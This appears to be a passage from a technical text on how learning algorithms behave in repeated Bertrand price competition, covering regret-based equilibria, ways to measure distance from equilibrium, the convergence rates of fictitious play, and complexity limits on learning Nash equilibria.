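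For some learners, the theory gives a guarantee about regret instead of Nash equilibrium. Regret is how much more a player would have earned by playing the best single action in every round. If A earned 300,000 over a run, and its best fixed price of 41 would have earned 350,000 against the same rival prices, its regret is 50,000. A no-regret learner's regret per round shrinks to zero.

Swap regret is a stricter measure. It is how much more A would have earned by replacing each price it charged with the best substitute for that price, for example 41 whenever it charged 45 and 30 whenever it charged 33.

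Each measure has a matching kind of equilibrium, in which the sellers' prices may be correlated. Imagine a mediator who draws a pair of prices from a distribution that both sellers know, and privately tells each seller its own price.

- The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither seller, after hearing its price, would gain by charging a different one.
- It is a coarse correlated equilibrium if neither seller would gain by deciding beforehand to ignore the mediator and always charge one fixed price.

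Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Real sellers have no mediator to recommend prices, but the record of the prices they charged together also gives a joint distribution over prices. If both sellers' swap regret per round shrinks to zero, that distribution approaches the set of correlated equilibria. If only their ordinary regret per round does, it approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

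The difference matters in the game with cost 0 and steps of 0.01. Suppose both sellers charge 0.02 in half the rounds and 0.04 in the other half, always together. Each earns 0.01 in the rounds at 0.02 and 0.02 in the rounds at 0.04, an average of 0.015. If one seller instead always charged 0.01 or always charged 0.04, it would average 0.01. Always charging 0.02 would average 0.015, and so would always charging 0.03, which sells nothing in half the rounds and wins the whole sale in the rest. No fixed price does better than the pattern, so neither seller has any regret and the pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a seller who charged 0.03 in place of 0.04, and still charged 0.02 in the other rounds, would earn 0.03 instead of 0.02 in half the rounds. Both sellers therefore have swap regret, and the pattern is not a correlated equilibrium.

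Maiti, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners*, prove that the same reasoning removes every high price from a correlated equilibrium. Take the highest price that either seller ever charges, and suppose it is at least three steps above cost. In the rounds when A charges it, A either ties with B or sells nothing. One step lower, A would win the whole sale in every tied round. At three steps above cost, that means earning two steps of margin instead of one and a half, and the gain is larger at higher prices. If A never ties at its highest price, it earns nothing there and would do better one step above cost. (If B is charging cost in those rounds, B is the one who should move up.)

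The only prices that survive are cost, one step above cost and two steps above cost, the same three as in the grid calculation. Each seller's average profit is therefore at most what it would earn by serving the whole market at one step above cost. With a cost of 20, demand of 50 and whole-number prices, that is 50 a round, compared with 1,000 each when both charge 60.

Ordinary regret gives no such limit. Maiti and colleagues prove that, for any demand that falls with price, two sellers without ordinary regret can keep earning a fixed share of monopoly profit at supracompetitive prices (those above the stage game's Nash equilibrium price), however fine the grid. When they computed the best such outcome numerically, each seller's share was about 37 percent. In the running example, with a cap of 100 and demand fixed at 50, this corresponds to an average price of about 79.

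That figure is the most such sellers can sustain, and the theorem does not imply that any particular learner will reach it. Some no-regret learners are also mean-based, meaning that they rarely choose a price whose average profit so far is clearly worse than another's. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* proves that mean-based algorithms end at or next to the Nash price in several symmetric Bertrand games. The paper also computed coarse correlated equilibria, which stayed close to the Nash price when demand shifted gradually between sellers as their prices changed, but spread much further in the winner-takes-all market.

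The limit also depends on how many sellers there are and which guarantees they have. Maiti and colleagues construct a case in which a seller without swap regret shares high profits with a rival that has only the ordinary guarantee, so one such seller is not enough to force prices down. Two are enough in a market of three or more. Even sellers with only the ordinary guarantee lose most of their room for high profits as the market grows, and in the computed examples their possible profit was negligible with more than five firms.

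### Questions to answer before calling a run off target

- Which prices could the sellers choose? The equilibria on that grid are the target, and the highest of them is the fair starting point for measuring an excess.
- Could each seller supply every buyer, and whose bid sets the price? If neither seller could supply everyone, the cap on bids may matter more than the cost.
- Were costs equal and the goods identical? A rival with higher costs or a distinctive product can put the equilibrium price well above a seller's own cost.
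- Did the sellers remember past prices and value later profits? If either was missing, the single round supplies the target. If both were present, the analyst should check whether each seller's whole strategy is a best response to the other's.
- What does theory guarantee for this learning rule? A guarantee about ordinary regret alone does not imply that prices will fall to the Nash level.

The analyst should answer these questions before seeing the prices. Patient sellers can sustain any price from 20 to 100 as an equilibrium of the repeated game, so an analyst who chooses the equilibrium afterwards can find one that fits almost any run.

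## Measuring how far play is from equilibrium

Even when an analyst knows which equilibrium a run should reach, two reasonable measures of the run's distance from it can lead to opposite conclusions. Take the grid market with a cost of 0, price steps of 0.01 and buyers who want one unit in total. It is in equilibrium when both sellers charge 0, both charge 0.01 or both charge 0.02. Suppose A charges 0.02 and B charges 0.50. Buyers pay 0.02, so the run is at equilibrium if we measure by market price. But it is far from equilibrium if we measure how much a seller could gain by changing its price, because A could charge 0.49, still make the sale and earn almost 25 times as much.

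### Distance in prices and in strategies

The simplest measure is the gap between the observed price and the equilibrium price. Researchers usually rescale this gap to compare markets, but they do so in different ways. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* uses an index that is 0 at the highest equilibrium price on the grid and 1 at the price that would maximise the sellers' joint profit. For sellers of identical goods, *How language model agents reshape price competition* sets 0 at marginal cost instead. In its market, marginal cost is 0.10, the highest equilibrium price is 0.126 and the ceiling is 0.36. Two sellers who both charge 0.126 score 0.10 on this second index but would score 0 on the first.

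An average price can also be misleading. In the market with slightly different goods, where the equilibrium price is about 1.47, a seller who charges 1.20 half the time and 1.74 the other half averages 1.47 but never charges it. The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem by measuring the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution of prices into another. When the target is a single price, it equals the average absolute gap between the seller's prices and that price, which here is 0.27.

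*Mean-based algorithms* uses this distance in a market with a cost of 0.1 and prices from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. That market has two equilibria, one where both sellers charge 0.1 and one where both charge 0.2. The paper measures distance from 0.2 because sellers earn a profit there, so two sellers who settled at 0.1 would show a distance of one step even though they were at an equilibrium. The measure also requires each seller's actual probabilities. An experimenter can read them off the program, but a regulator would have to estimate them from many rounds, during which the strategies may change.

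### What a player could gain by switching

Another approach measures how far play violates the definition of equilibrium. A player's deviation gain is the most it could gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. NashConv is the sum of all players' deviation gains, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. In the opening example, A could gain 0.47 by moving to 0.49, and B could gain 0.01 by matching A's price, so NashConv is 0.48.

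The literature has several names for this quantity. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) calls it the total gap, or the duality gap in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls it exploitability when there are two players. But *OpenSpiel* (2019), a paper on a software library for learning in games, defines exploitability as NashConv divided by the number of players. Two papers can therefore report exploitabilities that differ by a factor of two for the same play in a two-player game.

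Calculating a deviation gain doesn't require knowing the equilibrium. *Learning in Mean Field Games* (2022), a survey of games with very large populations, points out that one best response to the current play is enough. The calculation does require the payoff function, meaning what each player would have earned from every alternative. This is easy on a grid of 21 prices with known costs and demand, but hard when the alternatives are plans for a whole series of rounds. Researchers then sometimes search only strategies they have already computed. *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the result indicates learning progress but not closeness to a true best response. A partial search can only understate the gain, so a small result is weak evidence of equilibrium.

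In the grid market, sellers who both charge p earn p/2 each. A seller who undercuts by one step earns p − 0.01, so the gain from deviating is p/2 − 0.01 for any p of at least 0.02.

| Both sellers charge | Each earns | Best undercut earns | Deviation gain | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.015 | 0.03 |
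| 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

NashConv here equals p − 0.02, which is also the gap between the price and the highest equilibrium price, so the two measures agree as long as the sellers charge equal prices. They also agreed when *How language model agents reshape price competition* paired seven standard learning algorithms in all 28 possible ways. In 25 pairings the final price was in the equilibrium range, and the same 25 had a NashConv below 5 percent of monopoly profit. The worst pairing was two copies of UCB (upper confidence bound), an algorithm that favours prices that could plausibly still turn out to earn a high profit. Their price ended near the ceiling, and NashConv was 217, compared with a monopoly profit of 260.

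With more than two sellers, prices in a run can look far from equilibrium even when the deviation gain is zero. If two sellers charge 0 and a third charges 0.50, the third earns nothing, but no seller can earn more by changing its price alone, so this is an exact equilibrium. The same may be true of the seven-seller runs in the electricity-auction experiment, where on average five sellers had settled and two kept fluctuating. If the five were charging 20 and the other two stayed at or above 20, no seller had anything to gain by changing its price, and those runs were in effect at equilibrium.

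The last stretch of a run may be slow partly because the gain from undercutting shrinks as prices fall. Undercutting nearly doubles a seller's profit at a price of 0.50, adds 60 percent at 0.05 and adds nothing at 0.02. A learner should slow down as it gets close to equilibrium if it moves in proportion to the gain, or if it has to detect the gain amid its rival's random experiments. This explanation is inferred from the payoffs rather than measured. It also can't explain runs that are slow from the start, such as those of the electricity agents with large memories.

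### How small is small enough

Learning agents rarely reach a deviation gain of exactly zero, so researchers use approximate equilibrium instead. An ε-equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by switching alone. Two sellers who both charge 0.05 are at a 0.015-equilibrium. Any play is an ε-equilibrium for a large enough ε, so calling play an approximate equilibrium means little without giving the value of ε.

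A NashConv value also needs a scale to show whether it is large or small. Suppose the grid market has a price ceiling of 1, so a monopolist would earn 1. If two sellers both charge 0.06, NashConv is 0.04, which is only 4 percent of the monopoly profit and would pass a 5 percent test. Yet each seller earns 0.03 and could earn 0.05 by undercutting the other, an increase of two-thirds.

*Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* treats ε as an allowance for error in the model, since no model describes a player's payoffs exactly. It argues that Nash equilibrium succeeds if ε is small, whether or not play looks like an equilibrium. In *Measuring Players' Losses in Experimental Games*, Levine and Fudenberg (1997) applied this kind of standard to three laboratory experiments, allowing for what players could not have learned from the play they saw. Players lost on average between $0.03 and $0.64 by not choosing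 better, with between $2 and $30 at stake. But the small losses implied a narrow range of outcomes in only one of the experiments.

In pricing games, small losses are compatible with a wide range of outcomes. Suppose prices can take any value up to 1 and each seller draws its price at random. A seller charges more than p with probability 0.1/p for every p from 0.10 up to 1, and charges exactly 1 with the remaining probability of 0.1.

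- Any price from 0.10 up to just below 1 wins the sale with probability 0.1/p, so it earns 0.1 on average.
- A price of exactly 1 sells only in a tie, and earns 0.05.
- A seller who follows the random rule therefore earns 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.095.
- The best it could do is 0.1, so its deviation gain is 0.005.

That is the same deviation gain as when both sellers charge 0.03 on the grid. But here the sellers charge 0.33 on average, and buyers, who take the lower price, pay 0.19. Baye and Morgan (2004), in *Price Dispersion in the Lab and on the Internet*, similarly find that a little bounded rationality among sellers is enough to explain why prices stay spread out in real and laboratory markets that closely resemble Bertrand's.

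A small deviation gain ε can support the theory's claim about incentives even when its price forecast is badly wrong. Economists can therefore use the deviation gain to judge whether sellers respond to incentives, but a regulator who wants to know what buyers will pay should look at the price.

### Average play and current play

"The run converged" can mean that the players' average strategy over all rounds approached an equilibrium, or that their current strategies did. The two can be very different. In a game where two players each show heads or tails, one player wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. In equilibrium, both show heads half the time. If each player's chance of showing heads keeps swinging between 90 and 10 percent, its average can still be 50 percent. But in a round when one player has a 90 percent chance of showing heads, an opponent who knew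 this could win 0.8 on average.

This happens with widely used algorithms. Cai and colleagues explain that when both players in a zero-sum game have no regret in the long run, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium, but the strategies they actually play can cycle or become chaotic.

Average play can also lag behind current play. If a price falls steadily from 100 to its equilibrium of 20 over 100,000 rounds and then stays there for another 100,000, the average over the whole run is still 40.

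"Time-average convergence" also has a second meaning. In *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, it means that the share of rounds in which all players choose target actions approaches 100 percent. This test is stricter, and the swinging coin players' success on average would not help them pass one like it. The same paper uses "last-iterate convergence" to mean that the probability of choosing a target action in the current round approaches 100 percent.

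A result about the last round alone can show little about the rest of play. As Cai and colleagues point out, a player could use any no-regret algorithm until the last round and then play the average of its earlier strategies. The last round would be close to equilibrium, but the earlier ones might not be. They therefore require a bound that holds at every round. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) adds that such a bound also covers a round picked at random, whereas a bound for a random round doesn't cover the current one.

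### When to call a run finished

Some experimenters stop when play stops changing, as Calvano and colleagues did after 100,000 rounds without a change in either strategy. But play can settle somewhere other than an equilibrium. *Learning in Mean Field Games* warns that an algorithm has not necessarily reached a Nash equilibrium even if the difference between successive strategies shrinks to zero. For example, a price that starts at 60, falls by 10 in the first thousand rounds, and then falls by half as much in each thousand that follows will settle at 40, whatever the equilibrium is.

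The strategies may also have stopped changing only temporarily. Suppose that events which would change a seller's strategy arrive at random, on average once every 20,000 rounds. A stretch of 100,000 rounds without a change is then rare, but a simulation that runs until one occurs will stop after about 3 million rounds on average, and the experimenter will declare convergence during a pause. Such pauses are more likely once agents have stopped exploring. The remedy is to calculate the deviation gain after stopping, as Calvano and colleagues did in effect when they checked whether each strategy was a best response.

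Another rule tests whether prices are near the target. *How language model agents reshape price competition* divides each run of ten million rounds into blocks of 10,000. It counts prices as having arrived once the average price in every later block is no more than half a grid step above the highest equilibrium price. Without the half step, random noise could make sellers who have settled at that price appear to have left it. A pause at a high price doesn't count as arrival under this rule, but the rule can't show whether prices would stay near equilibrium after the run ends.

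Many experiments run for a fixed number of rounds and measure play only at the end. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* runs 250,000 rounds and takes the median price over the last 1,000. A window that short cannot show a slow trend. A price that falls steadily from 100 to 20 over 100,000 rounds moves by only 0.8 in 1,000 rounds, which looks flat if there is any noise. Comparing two windows that are far apart would show the fall.

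### What to report

A claim that play did or did not converge should come with the distance measure, the target equilibrium, the rounds examined, the number of runs and the share of runs that converged. Published experiments vary a good deal on these points.

| Experiment | Measure | Target | Window | Runs | Result reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity auction, two equal sellers | Average offer | 20, within a noise tolerance | Last 5,000 rounds | 100 | 100 of 100 arrived |
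| *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* | Price index | Highest equilibrium on the grid | Last 1,000 of 250,000 rounds | 10 per pairing and market | Average index; almost all runs settled |
| *Mean-based algorithms* | Wasserstein distance | Higher of two equilibria | Current strategy throughout | 10 per algorithm | Average and standard deviation |
| *How language model agents reshape price competition* | Market price and NashConv | Three lowest grid prices | Last 250 of 10 million rounds | 10 per pairing | 25 of 28 pairings arrived |

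The share of runs that reach equilibrium matters because an average can describe a result that no run produced. If nine runs end 0.02 from equilibrium and one ends 0.92 away, the average distance is 0.11, which wrongly suggests that all ten narrowly missed. The number of runs matters even when all of them reach equilibrium, because if one run in five would fail, ten runs would still all succeed about 11 percent of the time.

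## How long convergence should take according to theory

A run that is still far from equilibrium after 100,000 rounds counts against the learner only if it should have converged by then. Mathematicians have studied convergence times since about 1950, mostly for fictitious play, a learning rule in which each player best-responds to the opponent's past frequencies of play. Their most precise results are for two-player zero-sum games, and even in these games fictitious play can converge extremely slowly.

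### Fictitious play by hand

George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1949 as a way to compute equilibria. Each player starts with any action. From then on, each player tracks how often the opponent has used each action, treats those frequencies as the opponent's probabilities, and plays whatever does best against them.

In rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1 point, a loss −1 and a draw 0. In equilibrium, each player uses each action a third of the time. Suppose both players start with rock and then always choose the action with the highest score, which is the total it would have earned against all of the opponent's moves so far. If both break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors, they have identical records and always make the same move.

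| Round | Both play | Rock's score afterwards | Paper's score | Scissors' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | Paper | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Paper | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Paper | −3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | Scissors | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | Scissors | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 7 | Scissors | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 8 | Scissors | 1 | −3 | 2 |
| 9 | Scissors | 2 | −4 | 2 |
| 10 | Rock | 2 | −3 | 1 |

After round 3, paper and scissors are tied, and the tie rule keeps both players on paper for one more round. Scissors then leads until rock ties it after round 9. The players then play rock for seven rounds, paper for nine and scissors for eleven. The runs lengthen because each new round changes the past frequencies less than the one before.

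The frequencies approach one third each. This shrinks the duality gap, which is the sum of the two players' gains from deviating. These figures follow from formulas in Wang's (2025) *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*.

| Rounds played | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11% | 33% | 56% | 0.44 |
| 36 | 22% | 33% | 44% | 0.22 |
| 900 | 31.1% | 33.3% | 35.6% | 0.044 |
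| 90,000 | 33.1% | 33.3% | 33.6% | 0.0044 |

Only the averages converge. After round 900, both players play rock 61 times in a row.

The gap becomes ten times smaller each time the number of rounds grows a hundredfold, so it shrinks like 1/√t, or t^(-1/2), where t is the number of rounds. This rate follows from how the scores grow. When both players make the same moves, the gap equals twice the highest score divided by t. An action draws against itself, so repeating it leaves its score unchanged. The highest score therefore rises only when the players overshoot, as they did in round 4 by playing paper after scissors had caught up. Overshooting becomes rarer as runs lengthen, so the highest score grows like √t.

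### From Robinson's proof to arbitrarily slow games

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. She didn't state a rate, as *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) points out, but her proof implies one. If the players have m and n actions, the gap shrinks at least as fast as t^(-1/(m+n−2)), apart from a constant factor. For rock-paper-scissors this guarantees only t^(-1/4), although the actual rate is t^(-1/2). In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that t^(-1/2) holds in every zero-sum game.

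Daskalakis and Pan (2014) disproved the conjecture for players who may break ties in any way, in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*. In their game, two players each name a number from 1 to n, and the first player wins 1 from the second if the numbers match. If ties are always broken in the way that slows learning most, the gap shrinks only like t^(-1/n). But Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono proved in 2021 that the gap shrinks like t^(-1/2) in the same game when each player breaks ties in a fixed order.

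Wang then found a game that converges slowly and has no ties after the first round. Nine of its ten actions form three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors. The players stay within one copy for a long time and then move to the next. The payoffs that link the copies cancel earlier progress, so each copy behaves as if fictitious play had just restarted. The gap shrinks like t^(-1/3). By Wang's formulas, it is still about 0.0011 after 38 million rounds, a level that ordinary rock-paper-scissors reaches in about 1.4 million.

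In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (November 2026), Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono went further. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they built a game in which the gap shrinks like t^(-1/k), again without ties after a prescribed first move. They developed the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini, and it was verified in the proof-checking language Lean.

The construction exploits the fact that the highest score in rock-paper-scissors rises fastest, per round, in the early cycles, which are short. Extra actions keep sending the players back to shorter cycles:

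- The players run through a block of cycles, for example cycles 10 to 19.
- An "endpoint" action, whose score trails the leader's until the block is complete, becomes the best response for one round.
- The players then use two groups of "reset" actions. The first group lowers the scores of all the original actions, and the second raises them until the differences between them match those at the start of cycle 11.
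- The next block runs from cycle 11 to cycle 21 instead of continuing from cycle 20. All the original scores are now higher by the same amount, which does not affect the choice between them.

Block q lasts a number of rounds proportional to q² and raises the highest score by an amount proportional to q. After Q blocks, the highest score has grown as Q² and the number of rounds, t, as Q³, so the gap shrinks as 1/Q, or t^(-1/3). Abernethy and colleagues then repeat the procedure, each time starting from the enlarged game, to get rates of t^(-1/4), t^(-1/5) and so on.

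| k | Actions per player | Gap shrinks like | Extra rounds for a tenfold smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | t^(-1/2) | 100 times as many |
| 3 | 11 | t^(-1/3) | 1,000 times as many |
| 4 | 20 | t^(-1/4) | 10,000 times as many |
| 8 | 76 | t^(-1/8) | 100 million times as many |

Therefore, no single power of t limits how slowly fictitious play can converge across all zero-sum games. In a game with k = 8, a learner that needs 100,000 rounds to reach some gap would need ten trillion to make that gap ten times smaller.

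However, the larger games would be a poor guide to what an experimenter is likely to see. With payoffs scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the gap in the 20-action game is roughly 10^(-56) times t^(-1/4), far too small to matter, and the first phase of the slow pattern takes about 10^67 rounds. Abernethy and colleagues attribute these extreme numbers to cautious choices in the construction, so milder examples may exist. They also leave open which features of a game guarantee Karlin's rate.

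### When nobody plays the equilibrium action

Learning can also be slow in that players do not choose the equilibrium action at all for a very long time. *On the Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein, 2013) gives a zero-sum game with three actions. Action 2 beats action 1 for a payoff of 1, and action 3 beats both for only a tiny payoff e. In the only equilibrium, both players choose action 3.

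If both players start with action 1, action 2 then has a score of 1 and action 3 has a score of e. Both players switch to action 2, which draws against itself, so its score stays at 1 while the score of action 3 rises by e each round. Action 3 catches up after about 1/e rounds, or about a million rounds if e is 2^(-20). Writing the game down requires only about 20 binary digits, and each extra digit doubles the number of rounds. Brandt and colleagues call this growth exponential in the size of the game's description.

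But after 1,000 rounds, neither player could gain more than 0.001 per round by switching against the other's average play. The run is therefore close to equilibrium as measured by deviation gain, although neither player has yet played the equilibrium action.

Such delays can also occur without tiny payoffs. Brandt and colleagues built games in which every payoff is −1, 0 or 1. With 41 actions, players can go over a million rounds without playing an equilibrium action if the starting point and the ties are unfavourable. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (2023) proves that delays can be exponential in potential games, where a single shared quantity rises whenever any player makes a profitable switch.

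These results weaken an old argument for equilibrium. In the 1950s, the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa suggested that players who exploit what they know of an opponent's past moves might move towards equilibrium even in games too complicated to analyse. Both Brandt and colleagues and Daskalakis and Pan conclude that fictitious play is a doubtful explanation of how people reach equilibrium. That is a fair conclusion, but some other learning methods reach equilibrium quickly in the same zero-sum games.

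### Learning rules that are faster

Fictitious play never chooses an action that is even slightly worse than the best one, whereas smooth fictitious play gives every action some probability. After t rounds, that probability is proportional to e^(√t × average payoff), so smooth fictitious play favours actions with higher average payoffs more strongly as evidence accumulates. An action whose average payoff is 0.1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen after 100 rounds, and about 22,000 times as likely after 10,000.

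Roughgarden (2018) explains in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* that after a number of rounds proportional to log(n)/ε², where n is the number of actions, smooth fictitious play reaches average strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. Making ε ten times smaller still takes 100 times as many rounds, as in rock-paper-scissors. But the exponent no longer depends on the game, and going from 10 actions to 100 only doubles the number of rounds.

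The proof adds up the two players' regrets. Let v be A's average payoff per round.

- A's regret per round is the most A could have earned with one fixed action against B's average play, minus v.
- B loses whatever A wins, so B's regret per round is v minus the least that B could have held A to with one fixed action.
- When the two regrets are added, v cancels, and what remains is exactly the duality gap of the average strategies.

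The average play of any two learners therefore approaches equilibrium as quickly as their regrets shrink. Regret in smooth fictitious play shrinks like t^(-1/2), and Daskalakis and Pan report that some newer no-regret algorithms achieve log(t)/t. At that faster rate, getting ten times closer to equilibrium takes only a little more than ten times as many rounds.

In continuous-time fictitious play, an idealised version in which players adjust at every instant, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Players can switch at the exact moment of a tie, so they never overshoot and the highest score stops rising. Simulations lose this advantage because their rounds have a fixed length. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (Markakis and Santorinaios, 2026) recovers the 1/t rate, with a constant that depends on the game, by choosing how much weight each new best response gets instead of giving it the same weight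 as every earlier round. At each step, the method picks the weight that makes the gap smallest, subject to a small minimum that keeps the process from stalling. The two players have to choose the weight together, so the method is closer to an equilibrium solver than to a model of rivals.

These rates have two limits when applied to pricing agents. The theorems cover zero-sum games, but pricing is not zero-sum, since two sellers can both lose by undercutting each other. The theorems also assume full-information feedback, meaning each player learns what every action would have earned. The electricity-auction agents learned only the payoff of the action they took (bandit feedback), so they had to spend rounds exploring.

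### When players know only their own payoffs

The rates above describe particular learning rules. A different kind of result sets a minimum time for all uncoupled rules, in which each player starts out knowing only its own payoffs and learns about the others by watching what they do. Hart and Mansour (2007), in *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures*, asked how much information such players must exchange to reach a Nash equilibrium. Players exchange information through their actions, so if each player has two actions, one round carries at most one bit per player.

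Their simplest proof splits the players into two camps, each with a private list of action combinations. If the players choose a combination on a camp's list, all its members get their highest payoff. Otherwise, two of its members play a game in which one wants their actions to match and the other wants them to differ, so one of them always wants to switch. The game therefore has an equilibrium without randomisation exactly when the two lists share an entry.

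With 30 players, there are about 1.07 billion combinations. Checking whether two private lists overlap can require at least as many bits as there are combinations, a standard result in communication theory. Thirty players send at most 30 bits per round, so they may need nearly 36 million rounds. Fifty players may need more than 22 trillion.

Hart and Mansour proved a similar exponential minimum on the communication needed to reach equilibria in which players randomise. They used a large family of games, each with a single equilibrium, where the first player's equilibrium probability depends on the second player's private payoffs. The first player must receive an exponential number of bits to choose the correct probability.

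The players need exponential communication because of what Nash equilibrium requires, not just because their payoff tables are big. Hart and Mansour showed that the same players can reach a correlated equilibrium, in which private signals may coordinate their actions, with communication that grows only polynomially with the number of players. In their procedure, every player runs the same algorithm, which proposes a set of strategies at each step. Each player computes its own expected payoff from the proposal and announces it, while its large payoff table stays private.

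Hart and Mansour's proofs did not settle whether approximate equilibria require as much communication as exact ones. Roughgarden describes a later theorem by Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein for two-player games with many actions. In some of these games, the number of bits the players must exchange to reach an approximate equilibrium grows as a power of the number of actions, and a later improvement raised that power to nearly 2. Therefore, no uncoupled rule can reach approximate equilibrium in every two-player game as fast as smooth fictitious play does in zero-sum games. These are worst-case results, and a particular game may be much easier.

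### Whether an equilibrium that nobody can compute is a forecast

Another objection to equilibrium predictions comes from computational complexity, the study of how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Nash's proof that an equilibrium always exists doesn't provide a fast way to find one.

Computer scientists classify this problem as PPAD-complete. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) describes PPAD as a class of problems whose solutions must exist because of a particular combinatorial principle. The principle can be illustrated by a finite building with one-way corridors, where each room has at most one corridor leading in and one leading out. A person who starts in a room with a way out but no way in must eventually reach a dead end, because returning to an earlier room would require another corridor into it. But the building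 may have so many rooms that walking to the end would take impractically long. PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class, so a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all. Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

The objection is that a market can't be expected to reach an equilibrium that a computer can't find quickly. If a learning rule with simple steps always reached equilibrium in a modest number of rounds, running it on a computer would be a fast way to compute equilibria, and researchers doubt that a fast method exists. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* therefore presents its result that equilibria are hard to compute as evidence that convergence takes prohibitively long in some games.

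This is a strong objection to the claim that players will reach equilibrium in any game within a useful time, but it does not undermine the weaker claim that if play settles, it settles at an equilibrium.

Roughgarden gives three reasons for caution.

- Many games have several equilibria, so the prediction is often imprecise even when the equilibria are easy to compute.
- A critic should offer an alternative. Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria are easier to compute, but they can also predict less, and in the pricing game coarse correlated equilibria leave room for prices far above cost.
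- A fast algorithm doesn't show that players will find the equilibrium. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, solves zero-sum games quickly, but its steps don't resemble how people or firms make decisions.

Another possible reply is that players need only reach an approximate equilibrium, but this helps only partly. Every two-player game with n actions per player has an ε-approximate equilibrium in which each player uses a number of actions proportional to log(n)/ε². A computer can find one by searching the possible combinations in n^(log(n)/ε²) steps, up to a constant in the exponent. That is much faster than exponential time, but still impractical for large n and small ε. Rubinstein later gave evidence that no algorithm can do much better.

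Researchers have also asked whether any easily computed learning dynamic always leads to Nash equilibrium. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, note that an earlier impossibility proof used a degenerate game, one with unusual coincidences in its payoffs, and a strong assumption about how play converges. That proof supports the objection less than a proof about typical games would.

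### How this applies to two sellers

None of these obstacles explains slow learning in two-seller Bertrand competition. Complexity results describe how computation grows with the size of the game, and this game is tiny. If each seller chooses a whole-number price from 20 to 100, there are 81 × 81 = 6,561 pairs of prices, which a computer can check in a fraction of a second. The communication results do not explain it either, because there are only two sellers and the only private fact that matters to each is the other's cost.

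The objection could apply to a real electricity market with dozens of generators, limited transmission lines and several bids per generator. An analyst who predicts equilibrium prices in such a market should give evidence that the firms can reach them.

In the two-seller game, the time needed to converge depends mainly on how the sellers learn. Suppose both use fictitious play, start at a price of 60, set whole-number prices and choose the lower of two equally good prices. As before, unit cost is 20 and buyers want 50 units, so the highest equilibrium price is 22.

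| Price | First round in which fictitious play charges it |
|---|---|
| 59 | 2 |
| 47 | 14 |
| 30 | 132 |
| 25 | 594 |
| 23 | 1,979 |
| 22 | 5,935 |

Prices fall by one unit per round at first, because the best response is to undercut every past price. The decline slows once the record contains many old, higher prices. A seller at 23 compares selling to everyone at 22 with sharing some sales at 23, and 22 does not earn more until 23 makes up two-thirds of the rival's record. Both sellers therefore charge 23 for 3,956 rounds. They then stay at 22 for good, because 21 would never earn more.

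A seller who responded only to the rival's most recent price would reach 22 in round 39. Fictitious play takes about 150 times as long in the same game from the same starting price. It never discards an old round, so it is slow for much the same reason as the electricity-auction agents with the largest memories.

Before a run, an analyst who knows the learning rule and the payoffs can calculate how long convergence should take, then compare that with how long it actually took. No theorem gives this time for the electricity agents' neural networks, so an analyst has to estimate it from other runs of the same learner.

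## Telling a slow approach from a run that is stuck

For Q-learning sellers that ignore past prices, economists can work out where play ends and roughly how long it takes to get there. If the sellers never stop experimenting, and experiment rarely enough, they end up at the Nash equilibrium almost all the time. But getting there can take anything from a few hundred experiments to more than a computer could ever simulate, and a very slow run can look the same as one that has stopped for good.

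### How a shared price becomes permanent

A Q-learning seller keeps one number for each price it could charge. The number estimates what the seller will earn from now on if it charges that price this round and its best price afterwards, with later profits counting for less. After each round, the seller revises only the estimate for the price it has just charged:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (this round's profit + d × highest current estimate)

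The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves, and d is the discount factor. In most rounds the seller charges the price with the highest estimate. With a small probability ε, the exploration rate, it picks a price at random. (This ε has nothing to do with the ε of approximate equilibrium.)

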